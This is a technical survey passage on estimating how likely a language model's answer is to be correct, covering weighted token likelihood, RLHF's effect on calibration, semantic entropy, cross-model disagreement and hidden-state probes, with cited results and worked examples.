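Incidental words count as much towards an answer's likelihood score as the words that decide whether it is right. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a question about what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. A model might reply that on that date, Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon. The tokens for the date and Aldrin's name affect the score, even though they hardly affect whether the reply answers the question.

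Lin and colleagues propose a weighted average of the log-probabilities, $\sum_t w_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, with weights that sum to 1. An earlier method, TokenSAR, sets the weights by deleting each token in turn and measuring how much the meaning changes. This takes one comparison per token, and deleting part of a word can leave nonsense. Lin and colleagues instead ask the model whether its answer is correct, ignore the reply, and set the weights from the model's attention, which controls how much it draws on each earlier token. For a "when" question, more of the attention goes to the date.

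In the example of the year at the end of a sentence, giving the year a weight of 0.81 and each other token 0.01 lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.27. Lin and colleagues report significantly better AUROC than existing methods on three question-answering datasets with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models. The method still needs answers marked for correctness, because a model can have over a thousand attention heads, the components that each compute attention weights, and many track things like grammar. The researchers use the marked answers to pick the ten heads that best predict correctness. Those heads seem stable, since their rankings on two sets of questions had a correlation above 0.97.

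Relevance weighting can't help when the model gives the decisive word a high probability and the word is wrong.

### After preference training

Later training can undo a base model's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. It attributes part of this effect to the chat format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

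RLHF also changes the probabilities directly. It rewards answers that people prefer, with a penalty for moving far from the original model $p_0$. The best policy under this objective is

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and a small $\beta$ means a weak penalty. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model finds them equally likely. The usual way of fitting rewards to preferences gives A an advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives A a probability of 0.98. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) expects poor calibration for this reason, since the model becomes confident in nearly everything it writes, whatever its accuracy.

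The wording of a question may also matter more after chat training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the base model was already well calibrated on single phrasings of a question. It suggests that later training may overfit to particular phrasings.

Instruction tuning seems to harm the ranking of answers less than the calibration. In Aichberger and colleagues' results for short answers marked by a judge, G-NLL's AUROC was 0.726 for the base version of the smaller Llama and 0.722 for the instruction-tuned version. For Falcon Mamba, the figures were 0.728 and 0.719. If so, a curve fitted to marked answers could correct much of the miscalibration.

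The effect also depends on what the training rewards. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and calibration improved on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy. That reward uses no correctness labels, so it does not directly penalize confident errors.

### When the probabilities are hidden

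Aichberger and colleagues point out that G-NLL needs only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, which they expected most services to provide. However, OpenAI does not provide them for its reasoning models.

Access wouldn't fully solve the problem for these models. A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning $r$ before its answer, so the probability of the answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

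The probabilities of the final tokens give only $p(y \mid x, r)$ for the one chain the model wrote. If that chain ends with "so the capital is Sydney", the model will probably assign "Sydney" a probability near 1 as its final answer, even if most other chains would have led to "Canberra". Estimating the full sum requires running the model several times and comparing the answers.

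## When does agreement among repeated answers indicate a correct one?

Comparing a model's repeated answers requires only its replies, so it works even if the service hides token probabilities. The procedure is to sample several answers to one prompt, decide which of them mean the same thing, and turn the pattern of agreement into a score. Methods differ mostly in the last two steps.

### The majority share

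Short answers, such as a number or a letter, are easy to compare. A program extracts the final answer from each sample and returns the most common one, $\bar{a}$. Its confidence is the share of the $n$ samples that agree with it:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(a_i = \bar{a})$$

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compared this share with two alternatives on eleven models and nine reasoning datasets, drawing 40 answers per question at temperature 0.4. The first alternative divides the entropy of the answers by the maximum possible for that number of distinct answers, then subtracts the result from 1. The second is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers.

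Two patterns illustrate the difference. In the first, the top two answers have 50% and 49% of the samples, and eight others split the last 1%. In the second, the top answer has 50%, and nine others split the rest equally. The majority share is 0.50 in both. The gap is 0.01 for the first pattern and 0.44 for the second, while the entropy score is 0.67 for the first and 0.22 for the second, so the gap ranks the second pattern as more confident and the entropy score ranks the first higher. If the shares were calibrated, the top answer would have a 50% chance of being right in both cases, and the majority share would be the correct score.

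The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column gives the score of the best alternative method tested on each model, which was stated confidence for the two GPT models, P(True) for Codex, and length-normalized token probability for the others.

| Model | Majority share | Entropy score | Gap | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
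| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.324 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.384 |

All three agreement scores beat the baselines, and the choice among the three matters much less. However, the baseline for the open models is weak because it averages over every token of the output, including any reasoning. Later training also made agreement less reliable. On Olmo-7B, the Brier score of the majority share worsened from 0.202 to 0.239 after instruction tuning, and to 0.268 after reinforcement learning.

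Lyu and colleagues saw clear gains with as few as three to five samples. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the model gives an answer. A model that gives an answer 90% of the time will give it in all ten samples 35% of the time, so ten identical answers don't show that the model never gives a different one.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting identical strings understates agreement in free text, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* to deal with this. Their method uses another model to judge whether two answers entail each other, and groups them together if they do. "It launched on 1 October 1998" and "It launched in 1998" go in different groups, because the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first.

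The simplest version of the score counts the samples in each group. If $n_c$ of the $N$ samples have meaning $c$, then

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N} \ln \frac{n_c}{N}$$

Suppose that of ten samples, three give answer A in one wording, three give A in another, three give B and one gives C. The entropy over wordings, with shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, is 1.31. The entropy over meanings, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is 0.90. The difference comes entirely from the two wordings of A, and the choice between them has no bearing on whether A is right.

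The original version uses token probabilities instead of counts. It adds up the probabilities of the wordings in each group, takes the negative logarithm of each sum, and averages the results, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. Group probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.34. Long, improbable answers can produce the values above 100 mentioned earlier with this version.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on five datasets and six chat or instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). The version that only counts samples did about as well as the one that uses probabilities, so the method loses little accuracy when a model's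 probabilities are hidden.

The strict entailment test sometimes splits answers that a person would accept as the same. In one example, some samples gave the full date on which the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

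### Sentences and claims in long texts

Two accurate biographies of the same person can mention different facts, so comparing whole biographies is a poor way to check their accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues instead split a biography into single claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the model that wrote the biography answers each question three more times. They compute the semantic entropy of the three answers and the claim, then average it over the questions to score the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this score detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

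SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, samples several more versions of the whole text and checks each sentence of the original against each of them, so it doesn't need the questions. If eight of ten other versions support a sentence, that sentence's uncertainty is 0.2.

Checking that other sampled answers support a claim can cast doubt on a true detail they happen to leave out, while checking only for contradictions lets through an invented detail that none of them mention. Asking the model a direct question about each claim avoids both problems because every sample then has to address the same point, but it takes more model calls.

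### Scores from pairwise similarity

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers match. *Generating with Confidence*, by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, keeps the degree of similarity. It treats the $m$ sampled answers as points in a network and links answers $i$ and $j$ with a strength $g_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The degree of an answer is the sum of its links, $d_i = \sum_j g_{ij}$, including its link to itself. The uncertainty of the question is then

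$$U_{\text{deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i$$

This is the average dissimilarity of two answers drawn at random from the sample. The confidence in one answer is $d_i / m$, its average similarity to the sample. We can therefore use the same similarities to score either the question or a particular answer.

A second measure estimates the number of different meanings. It uses the normalized Laplacian of the network, $L = I - D^{-1/2} G D^{-1/2}$, where $G$ holds the similarities and $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal. If the answers fall into completely separate groups, $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. The score is

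$$U_{\text{eig}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues. Two unrelated answers count as two meanings, two identical ones count as one, and two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33. When the groups are fully separate, the score ignores their sizes, so a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split both count as two meanings.

Here are the scores for the ten samples in the earlier example, with a similarity of 1 within a meaning and 0 otherwise:

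| Score | Value | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 0.60 | answer A |
| Semantic entropy | 0.90 | the question |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.54 | the question |
| Number of meanings | 3 | the question |
| Average similarity of one answer | A 0.60, B 0.30, C 0.10 | each answer |

The last row applies to a system that shows the user answer C. In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) also train a classifier to convert an answer's similarities to the other answers into a probability that it is correct. Training the classifier requires answers already marked correct or incorrect, so this method is a learned estimator.

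### Joining agreement with token probability

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine token probability with agreement among samples to score a single answer $y_*$. They multiply an uncertainty score from its tokens by its average dissimilarity to $M$ sampled answers:

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(y_*) = U_{\text{token}}(y_*) \cdot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(1 - g(y_*, y_i)\big)$$

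If answers A and B in the example both have a token score of 0.5, A gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and B gets 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, whereas the token score alone would rank them equally.

The experiments used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on question answering, translation and summarization. With length-normalized probability as the token score, multiplying by dissimilarity raised PRR in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The average gain was about 0.03. The largest gains were in translation, where Mistral's PRR, for example, rose from 0.686 to 0.745. PRR fell only for Llama on summarization, from 0.458 to 0.450.

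Multiplying the two scores has a drawback. When all the samples agree, the second factor is zero, so the product is zero however improbable the tokens are, and a low token probability can no longer help detect a repeated error. Adding the scores would avoid this, but Vashurin and colleagues found that the product worked better overall.

### The consistency hypothesis

All of these methods assume that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this assumption in three versions:

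- **Sim-Correct:** right answers are more similar to other right answers than wrong answers are to right ones.
- **Sim-Separate:** right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- **Sim-Any:** right answers are more similar to all the other samples, right or wrong, than wrong answers are.

Only Sim-Any helps an estimator directly, since the other two require knowing which answers are right. To test it, the researchers collected two sets of similarities for each question,

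$$S^C = \{s(y_j, y_k) : y_j \text{ right},\, k \ne j\}, \qquad S^I = \{s(y_j, y_k) : y_j \text{ wrong},\, k \ne j\}$$

and used a one-sided t-test to check whether the mean of $S^C$ is higher. In the ten-sample example, if A is right, the right answers have a mean similarity of 0.56 to the other samples, and the wrong ones have 0.17. If B is right, the figures are 0.22 and 0.48, and the hypothesis fails for that question. So it can only be a claim about what usually happens.

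Xiao and colleagues used eight datasets: three with questions to answer, two with news articles to summarize, and three with requests to translate into the database language SQL. They drew 30 outputs for each item, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. The mean difference was positive for all three versions on all eight datasets, and largest for Sim-Correct. The evidence was less clear for single questions. On Natural Questions, they had to pool about five questions per group before 60% of the groups passed the test for Sim-Any.

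Some features of the test favor the hypothesis. For questions and summaries, an output counted as right if it shared enough words with the reference, and similarity between outputs was also mostly word overlap, so a correct output with unusual wording could be marked wrong and also look unlike the others. The test also mixed sampling temperatures, and text sampled at 1.5 is more likely to be garbled, which makes it both wrong and unlike the rest. The t-test treats pairs that share an output as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The word-overlap problem affects the SQL results less, because the researchers ran each query and checked what it returned. Those results also supported the hypothesis, but on two of the three SQL datasets the support was weaker for a model fine-tuned on the task, perhaps because that model's errors varied less.

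They also scored each output by its average similarity to the others. This score's AUROC was 0.82 on the conversational questions of CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on the SQL dataset Spider, compared with 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 for average token log-probability. For eccentricity, another graph measure, they reported 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31. These are so far below chance that the sign of the score was probably reversed. Flipping it gives 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, about as good as average similarity.

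### When the samples agree and are wrong

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the model repeats right answers much more consistently than wrong ones. Suppose all of a model's samples agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and on 20% of those it gets wrong. If it gets 70% of questions right, an answer with full agreement has about a 90% chance of being correct. On harder questions, where it gets only 20% right, that chance falls to 50%, assuming the agreement rates stay the same.

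Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such repeated errors are in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all share its meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. An error by a larger model is therefore more likely to be one that checking for agreement can't detect.

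Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 when all the wrong answers were inconsistent, and 0.36–0.54 when they were all self-consistent. The lower scores are largely due to selection, since Tan and colleagues chose these errors because their samples agreed. Other methods also performed worse, which is more informative. The AUROC of P(True), which doesn't compare samples, fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

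In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities to find confident errors and then checked whether those errors repeat. They tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 trivia and factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Such errors made up 0.2–0.5% of answers from the base models and 2.5–9.3% of answers from the instruction-tuned ones.

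| Model | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The table shows the share of confident answers that were wrong. For the base models, this share was no higher than about 5%, as a confidence of 0.95 implies, but for three of the instruction-tuned models it was about a quarter. The researchers then sampled ten more answers at temperature 0.7 for each confident error of the instruction-tuned models. In 68.4% of these cases, all ten repeated the same wrong answer. Confident errors were only about 5–16% of all errors, so most wrong answers in this test had lower probabilities.

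The exact rates are uncertain, because one of the paper's tables lists 1,768 confident errors for Qwen3-8B with a chat template and another lists 924. The paper also reports that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. This drop can't hold for instruction-tuned models in general, because Farquhar and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81 on older instruction-tuned models. The 0.51 figure may reflect a different mix of questions or errors, or a lower sampling temperature.

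In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026), Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues look for more evidence from the same model. They sample five solutions, repeatedly ask the model which of two is better, and measure how much the resulting rankings change. In their example, all five solutions reach the same wrong answer, 20, so the entropy of the answers is zero, but one solution moves from first place to last between rankings.

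Adding ranking instability to answer entropy raised AUROC on MATH-500 from 0.816 to 0.843 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.759 to 0.784 for DeepSeek R1. But this test measured how well the scores predicted whether all five answers were right. When a problem has one right answer and the five answers disagree, at least one must be wrong. This favors entropy and makes the AUROC values a poor guide to how well the method predicts whether a particular answer is correct. On HotpotQA, where the task is closer to recalling facts, the rankings added little.

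### When the samples differ and are right

Repeated answers can also differ in meaning and all be correct. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses the question "What is a date?", which a model could correctly answer by describing a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. If the model gives each description a third of the time, the semantic entropy is $\ln 3$, about 1.10, the same as for a model that gives three different wrong answers equally often.

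They propose judging each of $N$ sampled answers separately and using the share that is adequate:

$$\text{ProbAR}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(y_n \text{ is adequate for } x)$$

The first model scores 1 and the second scores 0. A model that repeats one nonsensical answer also scores 0, even though its entropy is zero, so in principle the method detects confident errors as well.

Ilia and Aziz tested this score, the share of adequate answers, on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per prompt. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, answering ambiguous factual questions, and guessing the next word of a text. The score was a better predictor than semantic entropy of whether the model's chosen output was right, on both ambiguous and unambiguous prompts.

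The judge may explain much of this advantage. For the passage questions it was Mistral-Nemo, a newer model with 12 billion parameters, which could check each answer against the passage. Semantic entropy only compares the answers with each other. A fairer test would also have the same judge assess the chosen output alone, to show how much the ten samples add. The share is also a score for the question, not for the particular answer shown to the user.

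An estimator that only compares sampled answers can't distinguish different valid answers from errors without information about how many right answers the question has. A system could use agreement scores only for questions with one expected answer, or ask the user to clarify the question first.

### Comparing with a different model

A repeated error may be specific to one model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing answers with a second model would therefore expose most of these errors, although disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

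In March 2026, MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* described a method based on this idea. The underlying paper is by Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They measure how much the target model's answers differ from each other and how much they differ from the answers of a set of other models:

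$$\text{AU} = 1 - \overline{s}_{\text{self}}, \qquad \text{TU} = 1 - \overline{s}_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$$

Here $\overline{s}_{\text{self}}$ is the average similarity between two of the target's answers, and $\overline{s}_{\text{cross}}$ is the average similarity between one of its answers and one from the set. AU, TU and EU stand for aleatoric, total and epistemic uncertainty. If the target always answers "Sydney", while three of four other models always answer "Canberra" and the fourth always answers "Sydney", AU is 0 and TU and EU are both 0.75.

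TU is the target model's average disagreement with the other models. The paper presents it as the sum of two kinds of uncertainty, AU and EU, but the target's similarity to itself cancels out of that sum. EU can also be negative. If the target answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%, and every other model answers "Canberra", AU is 0.42, EU is −0.12 and TU is 0.30. This makes the names a little misleading, but TU can still predict errors.

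Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five, so both scores used the same number of generations. TU had a higher average AUROC on every task, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to chance.

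A better AUROC didn't always give a better set of accepted answers. When the most uncertain 20% of answers were rejected, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with TU and 66.2% with AU on HotpotQA, but 73.0% and 75.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Misconceptions are a hard case for this method because different models may have learned the same ones from similar text. Gains were also small where correct answers can differ widely, for the reason Ilia and Aziz give.

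Cross-model disagreement separated right from wrong answers best when the target model's own answers agreed, including among the 5% of cases with the lowest AU. This conflicts with a rule that *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) proposes to save money. The system accepts an answer if the target's samples agree strongly, rejects it if they disagree strongly, and consults a second model, called a verifier, only in between. It would therefore accept a wrong answer that the target gives consistently, without consulting the verifier.

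Xue and colleagues estimated how well any score based on a single model's samples could predict correctness. They trained a neural network on all the entailment scores between ten answers, using answers marked right or wrong, and found that existing scores performed almost as well. A better network or more data might find patterns this one missed, so the true limit could be higher. Adding answers from a second model, Llama 3 70B, as a verifier raised AUROC by about 0.10 on two datasets and 0.07 on a third. Even a verifier weaker than the target model helped if the system gave its answers less weight.

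### The cost in model calls

Most of these methods draw about ten extra answers for every question, but the other work they require varies:

| Method | Extra answers | Comparisons or judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 3 to 40 | matching short answers |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | up to 90 entailment checks |
| Share of adequate answers | 10 | 10 judgements |
| Disagreement among five models | 10, two from each | similarity between answers |
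| Verifier | 10, plus 10 from the verifier when consulted | up to 100 more entailment checks |

A small model can do the entailment checks, so generating the sampled answers usually takes most of the compute. A reasoning model generates a whole chain of reasoning for each sample. Long texts require even more samples because each claim is checked separately. The biographies in Farquhar and colleagues' test had about seven claims each, so even one question per claim, answered three times, would take about 21 more answers.

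MIT News reports that measuring disagreement across models often took fewer queries than measuring a single model's consistency. But it requires access to several comparable models, and five small models take up more memory than one.

A verifier adds roughly $p N_v / N_t$ times the compute needed to sample the target alone, where $p$ is the share of questions sent to the verifier and $N_v$ and $N_t$ are the parameter counts of the verifier and the target. Xue and colleagues kept 95% of the gain in AUROC while sending 72% to 86.5% of questions to Llama 3 70B, depending on the dataset. With a 7-billion-parameter target, even the 72% share adds 7.2 times the compute of sampling the target. Tan and colleagues avoid the extra answers by having the verifier read the target's existing answer once and training a classifier on the verifier's hidden states. Training the classifier requires answers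 marked right or wrong.

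## How is a separate predictor of correctness trained, and does it work on new questions?

With answers marked right or wrong, a researcher can fit a predictor to the labels directly, instead of relying on agreement or token probability to track them. Most learned estimators follow these steps:

1. Collect questions like those the system will face, and record the language model's answers under the decoding procedure that users will get.
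2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Choose the input features. These can be the token probabilities, the text of the question and answer, or the model's hidden states, which are the vectors of internal activations it computes at each layer for each token.
4. Fit a classifier that turns the features into a number between 0 and 1.
5. Use marked answers that the classifier hasn't seen to correct its scores, so that they match observed frequencies, and test the result on yet another set of questions.

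Researchers call a small classifier on hidden states a probe. The simplest kind is logistic regression. If $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, the confidence score is

$$C(x, y) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Fitting means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that give the lowest cross-entropy loss over $n$ marked answers:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ z_i \ln C_i + (1 - z_i) \ln (1 - C_i) \big]$$

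A wrong answer scored 0.9 adds 2.30 to the training loss, and one scored 0.6 adds 0.92. If 70% of the answers with nearly the same hidden state are right, a score of 0.7 gives them the lowest average loss. Training therefore pushes the score toward the probability that the answer is correct.

Probes overfit easily. Each hidden state of a model with 7 billion parameters often has 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on 1,000 marked answers has more weights than labels. Some choice of weights will then almost always reproduce every label, even if the labels are random. A penalty on large weights reduces overfitting, but only a test on separate questions can show whether the probe has found a pattern that holds beyond its training data.

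The argument for using hidden states is that they contain more information than the scores computed from them. A fixed calculation turns the last hidden state into token probabilities, and a score such as entropy then reduces those probabilities to one number. Liang and colleagues rank hidden states above token probabilities, and token probabilities above the meanings of sampled answers, by how much information each carries. In their illustration, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gives samples that agree on a wrong answer to a math question, so semantic uncertainty is low, but its hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one example from a small model, and the extra information is useful only if a classifier can learn to use it from a limited number of labels.

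### Predicting success before the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. This prediction, called P(IK) for "I know", is a score for the question rather than for a particular answer. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label 1 and 10 times with the label 0. They added an extra output to the model, read it at the last token of the question, and trained the whole model with the cross-entropy loss.

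The table shows the results for the largest version, with 52 billion parameters, after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks. Neither training set included the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
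| LAMBADA (story completion) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its scores were poorly calibrated. Training on arithmetic cut its Brier score there from 0.194 to 0.042. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by scoring every question 0.5. More varied training raised AUROC on GSM8K, the unseen task, from 0.62 to 0.75.

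P(IK) also depended on what else was in the prompt. It was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" alone and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Misleading hints on mathematics problems raised P(IK) too, but less than good hints did.

### SAPLMA

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) left the language model unchanged and trained a small network on its hidden states. They called it SAPLMA, for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. Their data were 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For most topics, they took a true statement from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false one by swapping in a value from another row.

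The network had layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, or about 1.1 million weights, and was trained on a few thousand statements. It didn't simply memorize them. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, its accuracy on the training data was only 62.5%, compared with 86.4% with the real labels.

Each predictor was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. With the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give about 50%. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Using Llama 2's last layer instead of its middle layer lowered average accuracy by 12 points, to 71%.

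SAPLMA was worse at judging sentences that the model itself wrote, which is closer to what an uncertainty estimator has to do. On 245 sentences generated by OPT, its accuracy was 56–64%, depending on the layer. It rated about 70% of them true, but only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the labelled sentences, a few dozen, to choose a better cut-off. For the best layer, the cut-off rose from 0.5 to 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining sentences was 71%. Much of the loss therefore came from poor calibration.

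### Predicting accuracy on a whole task

Someone deciding whether to use a model for a new task may only need to know how often it will be right. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, estimated this from the task's questions alone. They computed a confidence score for the model's answer to each question, sorted the scores, and recorded the values at evenly spaced percentiles. A second, much smaller model (a "meta-model") then predicted the first model's accuracy on the task from this confidence profile. They trained the meta-model on other tasks where they had measured this accuracy.

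The experiments covered 91 datasets and four OPT and LLaMA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The meta-model beat every alternative method in 8 of 12 settings. On average, its accuracy estimate was as good as one made by marking 40 answers from the new task. At an accuracy near 50%, an estimate from 40 answers has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out tasks the model does very badly on, but not to choose between two similar models. The estimate also doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

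### How many marked answers are enough?

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared three ways to train a predictor on answers marked correct or incorrect. The first trained a small network on the frozen model's last hidden layer, as in SAPLMA. The second added LoRA, which inserts small trainable matrices into the model so that its hidden states can change. The third also used LoRA, but asked the model whether the answer was correct and trained it to reply with one of two tokens. They trained on about 20,000 answers from 16 datasets, kept another 2,000 for calibration, and tested mainly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The models were Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

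Training the predictor on about 1,000 marked answers was enough to beat prompting the untuned model or sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning. More data kept helping, but the gains slowed after about 5,000 answers.

The frozen network beat the baselines when MMLU gave the answer choices. When the model had to write its own answer, good performance required both LoRA and the worded question. Adding a penalty during tuning for moving away from the original model's predictions lowered calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%. AUROC hardly changed, at 70.2% without the penalty and 71.6% with it.

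This comparison may understate how well probes on frozen models work, because Kapoor and colleagues used the last layer, and Azaria and Mitchell got much better results from earlier ones. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) also found that probes worked best between halfway and three quarters of the way through the model. A probe on a middle layer of the frozen model might have closed some of the gap.

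The tuned predictors transferred fairly well within exam-style questions. They did about as well on social science as on other subjects, though their training data contained almost none of it. They also gave lower confidence to questions with no known answer. Predictors trained on written answers transferred to multiple choice more easily than the reverse, and the frozen network trained on multiple choice failed to transfer to written answers.

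### Training without correctness labels

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. The training targets come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong. Sampling is needed only to collect the training data. Once trained, the probe uses the hidden states from a single answer, which avoids the 5-to-10-fold increase in computation that the paper reports for semantic entropy itself.

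Kossen and colleagues report that probes trained to predict semantic entropy generalize better to new data than probes trained to predict accuracy. One possible reason is that variation between sampled answers means the same thing in every dataset, while accuracy labels also depend on how hard the dataset is and how its answers were graded. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

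Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses logic in place of labels. It takes a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to 1 and are far apart:

$$L = (1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

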